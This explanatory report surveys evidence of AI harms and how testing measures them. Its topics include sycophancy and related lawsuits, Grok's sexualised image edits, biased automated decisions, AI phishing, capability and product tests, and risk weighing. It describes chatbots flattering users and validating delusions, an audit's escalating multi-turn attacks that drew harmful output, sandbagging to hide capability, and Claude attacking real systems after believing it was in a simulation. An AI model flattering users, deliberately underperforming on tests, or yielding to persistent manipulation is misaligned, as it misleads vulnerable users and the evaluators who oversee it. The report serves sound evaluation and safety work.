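Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. Both estates have sued OpenAI. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause his estate's case while his mother's estate's case went ahead in state court, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

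The suspected mechanism is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people like to be agreed with, so training can reward agreement over accuracy. Too much agreement may make a healthy user slightly overconfident, but it may leave a user with the delusion that his mother is spying on him with no one to question it.

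In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who used the flattering chatbot became about a quarter more convinced that they were right and about a tenth less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and were more eager to use it again.

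Because the researchers assigned people at random, this is good evidence that flattery causes the change in attitude. It isn't evidence that flattery causes psychosis, since the participants were ordinary adults, the conversations were short, and researchers could not ethically run the same experiment on people who are losing touch with reality. Because people preferred the flattering version, a company competing for users has little commercial incentive to reduce the flattery.

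*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial on dependence, in which researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 adults for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

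The differences between the assigned groups were small and mixed. Personal conversations, for instance, slightly increased loneliness but tended to go with less emotional dependence than free conversation. The finding that made the news was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

That finding doesn't show that longer use causes loneliness, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot but let each person decide how much to use it beyond a minimum. Lonely people may simply have chosen to talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier than not using it.

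Time spent is also a poor measure of dependence on its own. Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, notes that counts of messages and sessions would miss a chatbot that encourages unhealthy attachment without producing forbidden content. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% is better in this respect because it is based on signs that people are neglecting relationships or obligations.

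Evidence on delusions shows that they occur alongside AI use, with possible cases making up a low share but a large absolute number. Evidence on dependence may also show how often it occurs. There is causal evidence that flattery by AI affects users' attitudes, but that is a much smaller injury than the ones in the lawsuits. It remains unproven that any of these harms is more common than it would be without AI.

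### Sexual images of real people and children

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, its built-in chatbot, would edit photographs of women and children to put them in bikinis or remove most of their clothes. Users could request these edits under a woman's own post, and Grok published the result as a public reply.

In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based these estimates on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period.

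The estimate for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. The 3 million figure depends more on definitions. The researchers saw only the finished images, not the originals or the requests, so it includes fictional adults and people who wanted such a picture of themselves. The New York Times counted fewer, at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women out of 4.4 million images over nine days. Even if only a tenth of those 1.8 million showed real women who hadn't agreed, Grok would have produced about 20,000 abusive images a day.

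There is little doubt that Grok helped cause this harm, because it made the image. The person who requested it shares the blame, but could not have got it from Grok if the product had blocked the request. X restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January and said a few days later that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

There is also fairly good evidence that Grok caused harm that would not have happened otherwise. People could already fake nudes with photo-editing software or "nudify" apps, and some of Grok's users would have done so. But the Times counted only about 310,000 images of any kind posted by Grok in the nine days before the craze took off. It is hard to believe that millions of people would have looked for an app if Grok had not been available, let alone posted the results where the victim would see them.

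AI-made child sexual abuse material is a separate and worse problem. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, confirmed 3,440 AI-made videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Some of the increase may come from better searching. Offenders often prefer models they can download and modify over popular products with filters, so a test of the most popular image generators would miss those models.

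The people depicted get no benefit that offsets these harms. Almost none of the many legitimate uses of image generators require the ability to undress a stranger in a photo, so a developer can remove it with little effect on those uses. The remaining uncertainty is how badly each victim suffers, which a count of images can't show.

### Wrong and discriminatory automated decisions

Automated decision systems harm people who may never know that software was involved. These systems usually learn from past records, and their errors often come from the gap between what the records contain and what the user wants to know. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives the example of a model trained on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients. It recommended sending people with asthma home because asthmatics had died less often in the past, but they had died less often because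 doctors treated them as emergencies. A hospital caught the error in testing.

The best-measured case of inaccuracy is the hospital sepsis tool from 2017. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the tool's scores against the records of about 38,500 hospital stays in Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, and the tool missed 1,709 of the cases. It also raised alerts in 18% of all stays, which gives staff a good reason to start ignoring them.

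Doctors and nurses diagnose sepsis without software, so they may still catch a patient the tool misses. The tool picked up 183 patients whom staff had not treated promptly, so it may have done a little good, but it also produced thousands of needless alerts. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether any patient died because a doctor trusted a low score.

The biased health-risk score, from a 2019 study, makes a stronger case for causation because the bias came from one design choice. The score's designers used the past cost of care as a stand-in for illness. American hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones, so the score rated the Black patients as healthier. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues discovered the bias and calculated in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* that removing it would raise the Black share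 of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The problem persists, though both examples are old and both systems are simple by today's standards. In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the face-matching software that police use to search their national database of photographs. At one setting, the software wrongly proposed a match for 0.04% of White subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The figure for Black women was 9.9%.

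The Guardian reported that police leaders raised the confidence required for a match, which reduced the bias, but reversed the change after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. An officer is supposed to check each match, so a false one doesn't automatically lead to an arrest. The test figures don't show how many innocent people the police questioned.

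Hiring software may affect more people than any of these. Derek Mobley is suing the company Workday, saying its software screened him out because of his age. In May 2025 an American judge allowed him to invite other applicants over 40 to join the lawsuit. Workday said in court papers that employers using its tools had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. That figure shows how widely the tools are used but is not evidence of bias, which Mobley still has to prove.

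The evidence that automated decisions cause harm is stronger than the evidence for chatbots. Whether they do more harm than the decisions they replace is less clear, because the doctors, officers and recruiters who decided before were biased and careless too, and hardly anyone measured how much. A good system can also save lives. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed a different sepsis tool in five hospitals. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed by staff within three hours. The researchers didn't assign alerts at random, so the staff who responded promptly may simply have been better at their jobs. Still, the contrast between the two sepsis tools makes it hard to generalise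 about automated decisions.

### Fraud and false advice

In early 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were AI-generated fakes. The worker sent about $25 million to the fraudsters.

A loss on that scale is unusual. Most fraud starts with a message, and Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured how well AI writes such messages in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They sent each of 101 people one of four kinds of email. Of those who received ordinary spam, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts and 54% for emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself.

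AI didn't beat the experts, but it is dangerous because it can reach thousands of people a day, while an expert who studies each victim can reach only a few. The experiment was small and measured clicks rather than thefts, but it shows that these models can trick people. Nobody knows how much of the world's fraud now depends on AI, since victims rarely know who or what wrote to them.

AI products can also do harm without a criminal's involvement, by giving false advice. In autumn 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed the schedule she followed to reduce the medication keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In another suit, a pastor claims that the chatbot's reassurance led him to put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive blood clot in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues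 OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Neither case has established what the patient would have done without ChatGPT.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain were given descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. Some had a chatbot, while the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. When the researchers gave the models the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, less often than people without a chatbot, and were no better than that group at choosing the right kind of care.

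This result is mild evidence of harm, because someone who is wrong about an illness may treat it wrongly. However, the chatbots made no clear difference to people's decisions about where to seek help. People left out important symptoms, or didn't recognise the right answer when the chatbot offered it. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Because the study used invented illnesses, it also didn't cover patients who have half decided to stop taking a drug and want someone to agree.

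Professionals seem to get more out of the same technology. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an assistant built on an OpenAI model that checked their decisions. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it, but their patients did not clearly fare better. OpenAI took part in the study.

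Experiments and cases like Arup's show that AI can cause fraud, and because AI makes fraud cheaper, it has probably increased the total amount. False advice from chatbots has been linked to harm but not yet shown to cause it, though lawsuits may establish that it did for individual patients. The evidence is mixed on whether chatbots leave people worse off than the sources they would otherwise use. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues, people who consulted a chatbot were worse at working out what was wrong than people who used their usual sources, but about as good at choosing where to seek help.

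## How do tests of capability differ from tests of products, and what does each miss?

In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, chatbots did far better when researchers typed in the full description of an illness than when ordinary people asked the questions. The first result is close to what a capability test measures, and the second is close to what a product test measures. Someone who saw only one of these results would badly misjudge the system.

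### How a capability test works

Testers begin with a threat model, a description of who might do harm, what they have to work with and which steps they must complete. They turn one or more of those steps into a task and get the best performance they can out of the model. They then compare that performance with what people can already do and judge whether the model has crossed a threshold.

Mythos Preview took over the 32-step simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls The Last Ones. The threat model is an attacker who already has access to a company's network and wants control of all of it, so the AI model starts inside. Taking over the network therefore doesn't show that the model could have got into it.

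AISI let the model use up to 100 million tokens (chunks of text, often a word or part of one) per attempt to draw out its best performance. The comparison with people is looser because the 20 hours a human would need is AISI's estimate. AISI also counted the steps each model completed, which is more informative than counting only complete takeovers. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

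AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, is built around industrial equipment. Mythos Preview at first failed there because it got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version, which took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

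AISI described the model's capability in words, saying it could attack small, weakly defended networks. Companies tend to use named thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, which means that a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true if "well-protected" means less than "fully hardened", but then the rating depends heavily on how a company words its threshold.

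A model can attack a network alone, whereas in biology it mostly gives advice and a person does the laboratory work. Testers therefore want to know about uplift, or how much better people do with the model than with the tools they already have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the model by itself, and people with the model. Dividing the score of people with the model by the score of those without it gives a ratio, where 1 means the model didn't help and 5 means people with it scored five times as high.

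Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of this kind with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the whole set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, so the models didn't appear to help.

But those percentages amount to roughly four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the true ratio could plausibly range from about 0.2 to about 2.8. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect large enough to worry about. The trial makes an increase that large unlikely for novices like these, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. This is why Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to set a limit in advance and test whether the effect falls within it, rather than report "no significant difference" and let readers take that as evidence of safety.

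The trial's results also can't be applied to trained biologists, and its models date from mid-2025. Large trials take months to plan and run, so their results usually describe models that companies have already replaced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from cheap benchmark scores and saving human trials for spot checks. That seems sensible, but it would first take enough trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, and very few have been run so far.

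A benchmark, a standard set of questions, is much quicker. DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to carry out a synthesis. The company Scale AI built it with CAISSI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, and tested about 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models were right about half the time, and the best ones about two-thirds of the time. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

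Scale's research lead said the team wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get, but those scores measure only how accurately the models answer questions. A search engine may have supplied the same correct answer, and a novice may not be able to use it. DualChem's more worrying result is that the models answered most questions even when they had recognised them as potentially dangerous, and were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

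### How a product test works

Product testers start by choosing a group of users and listing the harms that would be severe for that group. They set up accounts like the ones its members would have and hold conversations of realistic length. Experts rate the replies, and the testers work out how often the product failed. Someone has to keep measuring after release, because the product and the way people use it will change.

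In October 2026 Common Sense Media, an American watchdog group, published its test of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had launched in August. The product is the ordinary chatbot with extra instructions, filters and features that OpenAI switches on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds.

The watchdog Common Sense Media has five "Red Line" harms: self-harm and suicide, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, disordered eating, and the reinforcement of beliefs detached from reality. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a 95% minimum for detecting clear disclosures of a crisis. It also describes how testers play a range of teenagers, from curious to vulnerable to provocative, and often repeat a prompt because a chatbot's replies vary.

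Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the teen version launched and half after. The main test used 390 different prompts about mental health. Three psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of medical or mental-health professional, or a general medical service, so they couldn't shift the standard after seeing the replies. ChatGPT provided a resource in 77% of these cases before the launch and 74% after.

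The results depend heavily on what counts as a miss. Advice to talk to a trusted adult didn't count as a resource, though ChatGPT gave it 94% of the time after the launch, up from 87% before. ChatGPT's main failure in this test was leaving things out, since the clinicians considered much of what it wrote sound and it generally refused to supply methods of self-harm.

ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the experts thought none of them needed one. Teenagers who keep getting such referrals may learn to ignore them.

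The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The share of replies that included a hotline fell further, from 33% to 23% overall and from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression. The teen settings may not be the cause, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and September. Common Sense Media acknowledges this and also that it didn't measure how much its raters agreed.

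The most disputed result concerns alerts to parents. OpenAI offers to notify a parent, through a linked account, when a teenager's conversations suggest serious danger. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents' accounts and posed as four teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour. None of the new accounts triggered an alert. Accounts the testers had used for weeks triggered four, one of them three days after the first mention of a crisis. The testers inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how alarming a message is.

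OpenAI replied that a newly linked account needs about three hours before it can send alerts. A spokesperson said the researchers "didn't wait long enough", according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*. Common Sense Media then checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer.

OpenAI's objection explains the missing alerts for accounts tested within a few hours of being linked, but not for the others. Excluding the recently linked accounts does shrink a sample that was already small. If six accounts had been linked for long enough, the absence of alerts on all six would still be compatible with a system that alerts parents in nearly 40% of such cases. The delay is itself a fault. OpenAI disclosed it on a help page only after reviewing the draft report, so a parent who linked accounts during a crisis would have received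 no alerts for hours and had no reason to suspect it.

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), from McGill University, tested four chatbots in a more hostile way. An AI model played a user determined to get harmful material. It opened with something innocent and then pushed, over as many as 20 turns, toward one of ten forbidden goals, such as material that encourages a child to self-harm. Another AI model scored the replies, and human editors reviewed the scored transcripts. In 145 of 420 conversations (35%), the chatbot eventually complied in full.

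The researchers accessed three of the chatbots through both the public app and the API, the connection that other companies use to build products on the developer's models. The API usually has fewer safeguards.

| Chatbot | Attacks that succeeded through the API | Attacks that succeeded through the app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | about 7% |
| Meta AI | no public API at the time | 5% |

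Ordinary users don't get harmful material in 35% of conversations, or anything like it. That figure is for a skilled and persistent attacker, which makes the audit something of a hybrid: the testers pushed for the worst result, as in a capability test, but they did it to finished products. It is most useful for comparing companies, because the attacker and the judge were the same for all of them and the gap between 62% and 2% is far too wide to be chance. (Claude also helped the researchers to write their code and their report, but the models that did the judging came from a company outside the audit.)

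Meta AI's figure was low, but its filter cut off 87% of the conversations, often at the harmless opening message. Steel and colleagues chose not to measure excessive refusals because they expect companies whose chatbots refuse too much to lose customers and fix the problem. That is reasonable for an audit of harm, but a regulator who used the same score as a target would reward chatbots for refusing to talk.

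Outsiders can carry out every part of a product test except monitoring after release. OpenAI can look for signs of suicidal planning across all its users, as it did for its weekly estimates. Steel and colleagues found that none of the four companies publishes data on incidents involving its consumer chatbot, so watchdogs can only keep repeating their own tests.

### One success or thousands of clean trials

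A single success is enough to show that a model can do something. Once Mythos Preview had taken over the network in 3 of 10 attempts, the seven failures were little comfort, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance and they don't affect one another, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. (A real attacker might alert the defenders by failing, so this is a best case for the attacker.)

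Ten attempts are much less informative about the exact success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the later improvement to 6 in 10 could be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

Testers of a popular chatbot, by contrast, already know that it can give a bad reply, so they need to find out how often it does. To clear the product, they have to show that the rate is very low.

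Suppose that a product fails at a rate p and that testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we ask which p would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

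Rates that low matter for a product as popular as ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that roughly 1.2 million weekly users showed signs of possible suicidal planning. If each had one conversation about it that week, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 120 bad conversations. Even if ChatGPT for Teens had handled all 201 crisis prompts perfectly, the upper limit on its failure rate would have been 1.5%, or up to 18,000 bad conversations a week for the same number of users.

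It takes far fewer trials to show that a product is unsafe than to show that it is safe, and a test of 201 prompts is large enough only to show that it is unsafe. A product that misses 26% of them has a true miss rate of about 20% to 32% on similar prompts, well above the 5% that Common Sense Media allows.

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Asking a chatbot the same question thirty thousand times would show only how reliably it answers that question. A single good reply is also weak evidence. When Steel and colleagues repeated an attack with the same goal on the same system, the outcomes differed in 27% of cases, though some of the variation came from the attacker, which wrote new messages each time.

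An AI attacker can hold 30,000 conversations affordably, but psychiatrists can't read them all, so testers would have to rely on an AI model to judge most of them. That model makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one good reply in a thousand, it would raise about 30 false alarms over 30,000 trials, while a product that fails 1 time in 10,000 would produce only about 3 real failures. Experts could easily recheck the flagged replies, but they would never see any failures the model missed.

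### What capability tests miss

Testers can underestimate a model simply by stopping too early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens on a range of benchmarks, let them resubmit answers, and in some runs told them whether an answer was right. On several benchmarks, including those for hacking and advanced mathematics, performance kept rising well past the point where testers normally stop. Newer models reached higher scores at large token budgets, so tests with a small fixed budget may underestimate frontier models' capabilities by more with each generation.

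Tests with small budgets are still useful. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare results over the years, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. McFadyen and colleagues point out that low-budget tests also show what an attacker with little money could achieve, while high-budget tests show what a well-funded group could. Testers need to report results for both budgets, or at least say which attacker their budget represents.

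Outside testers may also run out of time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A few days is hardly enough to find the instructions and tools that bring out a model's best work, let alone repeat the runs that went wrong.

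Testers may even have an outdated version of the model. Some people argued in 2026 that Mythos Preview was not much better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* traces part of the disagreement to an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version from April, which had the same name.

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use. It might do badly on purpose to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to see the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because this can help them tell a deliberate failure or a refusal from a real lack of ability. This works only if the model writes down what it is doing.

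A model that believes it is being tested can also look worse than it is. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude attacked real systems after concluding that it was still in a simulation. The attack is good evidence of Claude's capabilities, but poor evidence of how it would act if it believed the target was real.

Tasks can also become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest short-format hacking tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, so AISI couldn't estimate how long a task would have to be before the model began to fail. Irregular had the same problem with simulated network attacks, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Once a model scores 100%, testers can't tell whether it is slightly or vastly better than the last one. Irregular's evasion tests, where the two models scored 51% and 52%, leave more room to measure progress.

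The obvious remedy is harder tasks, and AISI is adding active defenders to its ranges. But experts need a long time to build a realistic company network, and models have been improving quickly. AISI's ranges still had no defenders when it later compared downloadable models with frontier models.

### What product tests miss

A tester posing as a teenager is an adult following a script, and the account may not look like a teenager's. OpenAI estimates users' ages partly from how old the account is, when they use it and what they talk about. To test these estimates, Common Sense Media's researchers posed as young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and schoolwork, and OpenAI never switched the accounts to the teen version.

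A week of intensive use by researchers differs from the history a child builds up over a year, so OpenAI's system might do better with real children. But the testers told the chatbot they were 13, and it acknowledged this in its replies, so it is hard to see what further evidence of age the system would need.

Steel and colleagues deliberately used new accounts to isolate the safeguards, which left out the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Memory could help a chatbot notice that someone is getting worse, or help it become the only one that person confides in. A test on new accounts can't show either effect.

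Companies also change their products without warning. Partway through the McGill audit, Google released a new version of a Gemini model, so the researchers repeated the attacks through the API. The overall success rate rose only from 58% to 62%. But successful attacks aimed at self-harm fell from 10 in 12 to 4 in 12, while those aimed at cyberbullying rose from 1 in 6 to 6 in 6. The samples are small, so some of the change may be luck, but anyone who looked only at the overall rate would have concluded that the update made no difference. A parent or regulator who relied on the older results would have overestimated the risk of self-harm and greatly underestimated the risk of bullying.

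Harms that build over months are the hardest to catch. The longest conversations in the alert test lasted an hour. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) describes an earlier test in which chatbots often replied well in short exchanges about mental health but did much worse as conversations went on, missing hints and getting distracted. Testers can't reproduce months of use like Adam Raine's by typing for longer, because an adult reading from a script doesn't become lonely or stop seeing friends.

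To measure slow harms, researchers would have to follow real users, or companies would have to share what they see in their records. Following users takes time, and the product will have changed by the end, so the results would describe a version nobody uses any more. That is a good reason to also run quick, repeated tests, which can at least catch a sudden change for the worse.

### Testing with and without safeguards

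Testers can examine a model with its safeguards on or off. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should publish both results, because neither can replace the other. Testing without safeguards shows what a person could do after getting around them or stealing the model's parameters. When the safeguards are on, testers learn what a customer, even a determined one, could get out of the product.

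When a chatbot fails to help a tester make a chemical weapon, either the model lacks the ability or its safeguards stopped it. If it lacks the ability, weak safeguards do no harm for now, but they may be dangerously inadequate for the next model. If it has the ability, preventing harm depends on whether the safeguards hold. The tester can't tell which is true from the finished product alone, so Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators access to versions that don't refuse requests. For a model that anyone can download, the result without safeguards matters most, because users can remove the safeguards themselves.

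Everyday harms, by contrast, usually require only ordinary abilities. Any chatbot that can write a kind letter and keep up a friendly conversation can also write a cruel letter or keep a lonely teenager talking all night, so we learn almost nothing from testing whether it can. It is more useful to measure how often it does these things with its safeguards on and with its actual users.

Comparing the two conditions also shows how much the safeguards contribute, provided that nothing else changes. Steel and colleagues came close to this comparison by attacking both the API and the app. Gemini's app was no safer than its API, so any extra protection in the app did little against these attacks. For ChatGPT, 38% of attacks succeeded on the app and 62% on the API, but the app was mostly running a smaller model than the one they had attacked through the API. The safeguards, the smaller model or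 both could explain the difference. To separate the two effects, testers would need to attack the same model with and without its safeguards, and only OpenAI can provide that access.

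## How can a rare catastrophe be weighed against a common harm?

A capability test might find that a model takes over a network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a product test might find that a chatbot misses 26% of crisis prompts. These results cannot be compared directly because neither measures how many people are hurt. The usual approach is to estimate the expected harm behind each. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI risk, defines risk this way, as the average harm expected from a system's behaviour over a set period. For a single event, expected harm is probability times severity. For a harm that affects users individually, it is the number of users, times the rate at which they are harmed, times the severity of each case.

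Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes four senses of "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. Two people who agree on every number could therefore describe the risk of an AI catastrophe differently. One might call it tiny, meaning its probability, while the other calls it enormous, meaning its probability multiplied by the number of deaths.

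### Ranking harms and ranking tests

All the numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot has 1 billion users. Each year 1 in 1,000 of them is in crisis, and 1 in 10,000 of those dies because of something the chatbot did:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 deaths a year

Now take a catastrophe that would kill 1 million people and has a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 expected deaths a year

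The two harms are equal by this measure, but people would experience them very differently. The chatbot kills about 100 people every year, whereas the catastrophe has only about a 1% chance of happening in a century.

But a tester needs to know how much of each harm a test would prevent. Suppose that testing the chatbot removes 30% of the first harm, because the company can fix bad replies, and that testing frontier models removes 5% of the second. The chatbot tests would then save an expected 30 lives a year and the frontier tests 5. The frontier tests would save as many lives as the chatbot tests only if the catastrophe were six times as likely, at 6 in 10,000 a year.

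The 5% of the risk that the capability test would remove matters as much as the probability of the catastrophe. If no rival were close behind the developer, that share might be 30%, and the two tests would save the same number of lives. If a rival were about to publish an equally capable model, it might be almost nothing. Cost matters too, since a capability test that saves a sixth as many lives for a sixth of the money is equally good value. People argue much more about how likely a catastrophe is than about what share of the risk a test would remove, although the second question may well be easier to investigate.

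AI developers usually rely on capability thresholds to decide which risks are acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). These thresholds are based on what a model could do in the wrong hands, but they leave out how many people would try to misuse it and how far safeguards would reduce the harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes categories based on expected harm, with the response to each category fixed in advance.

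### Probabilities that nobody can estimate

Nobody can replace the invented 1 in 10,000 with a measured number. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and that there is little evidence on which to base an estimate. Anyone who divides a testing budget has still made a guess about catastrophic risk, whether or not they write it down, and that includes people who conclude that it should be left out of the calculation. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) criticize current methods for often relying on selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks matter most.

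In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend that analysts map each path from a hazard to a harm, then estimate its likelihood and severity. For an engineered pathogen, that might mean estimating how many groups would try, how many would get the materials, how many would produce enough of it, and how many would manage to release it. Experts can argue about each of these estimates more usefully than about "the probability of doom".

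The errors multiply, so if each of four estimates could be three times too high or too low, the result could be off by a factor of 81 in either direction. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 could then mean anything from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 810,000. Errors partly cancel in practice, so the extremes are unlikely, but the break-even point of 1 in 1,700 is well inside the range. The exercise is more useful for showing which step a model makes easier, and therefore what to test, than for deciding whether capability tests or product tests should come first.

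The chatbot side of the example is also uncertain, because nobody has counted the deaths that chatbots cause. Researchers with access to company records could narrow that uncertainty within a few years. They couldn't do the same for catastrophes, which are too rare to provide enough cases however much access researchers have.

A different problem arises when the possible loss is human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that a frontier model is safe, notes that the severity would then appear to be infinite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the risk would outweigh every everyday harm. All tests against extinction would also be equally valuable, however useless some of them are, so the calculation can't guide a tester. Finite numbers don't help much. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive, the two kinds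 of test in the example would be equally valuable at a yearly probability of about 1 in 13 million, and nobody can tell a risk of that size from one a hundred times smaller.

As a remedy, the paper suggests a principle from British safety regulation, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. A remote chance of extinction then justifies a cheap, effective precaution, but not unlimited spending. The principle makes the probability of catastrophe less decisive, but judging what a reduction is worth still requires some estimate of it.

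### Irreversible loss and worst cases

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers' safety frameworks typically cover a narrow set of risks that are both severe and irreversible. Every death is irreversible, but a company that learns why its chatbot failed one teenager can protect the next one. If people permanently lost control of AI, they would have no later chance to use what they had learned. This is a good reason to give such a loss more weight than it would get from its expected deaths alone.

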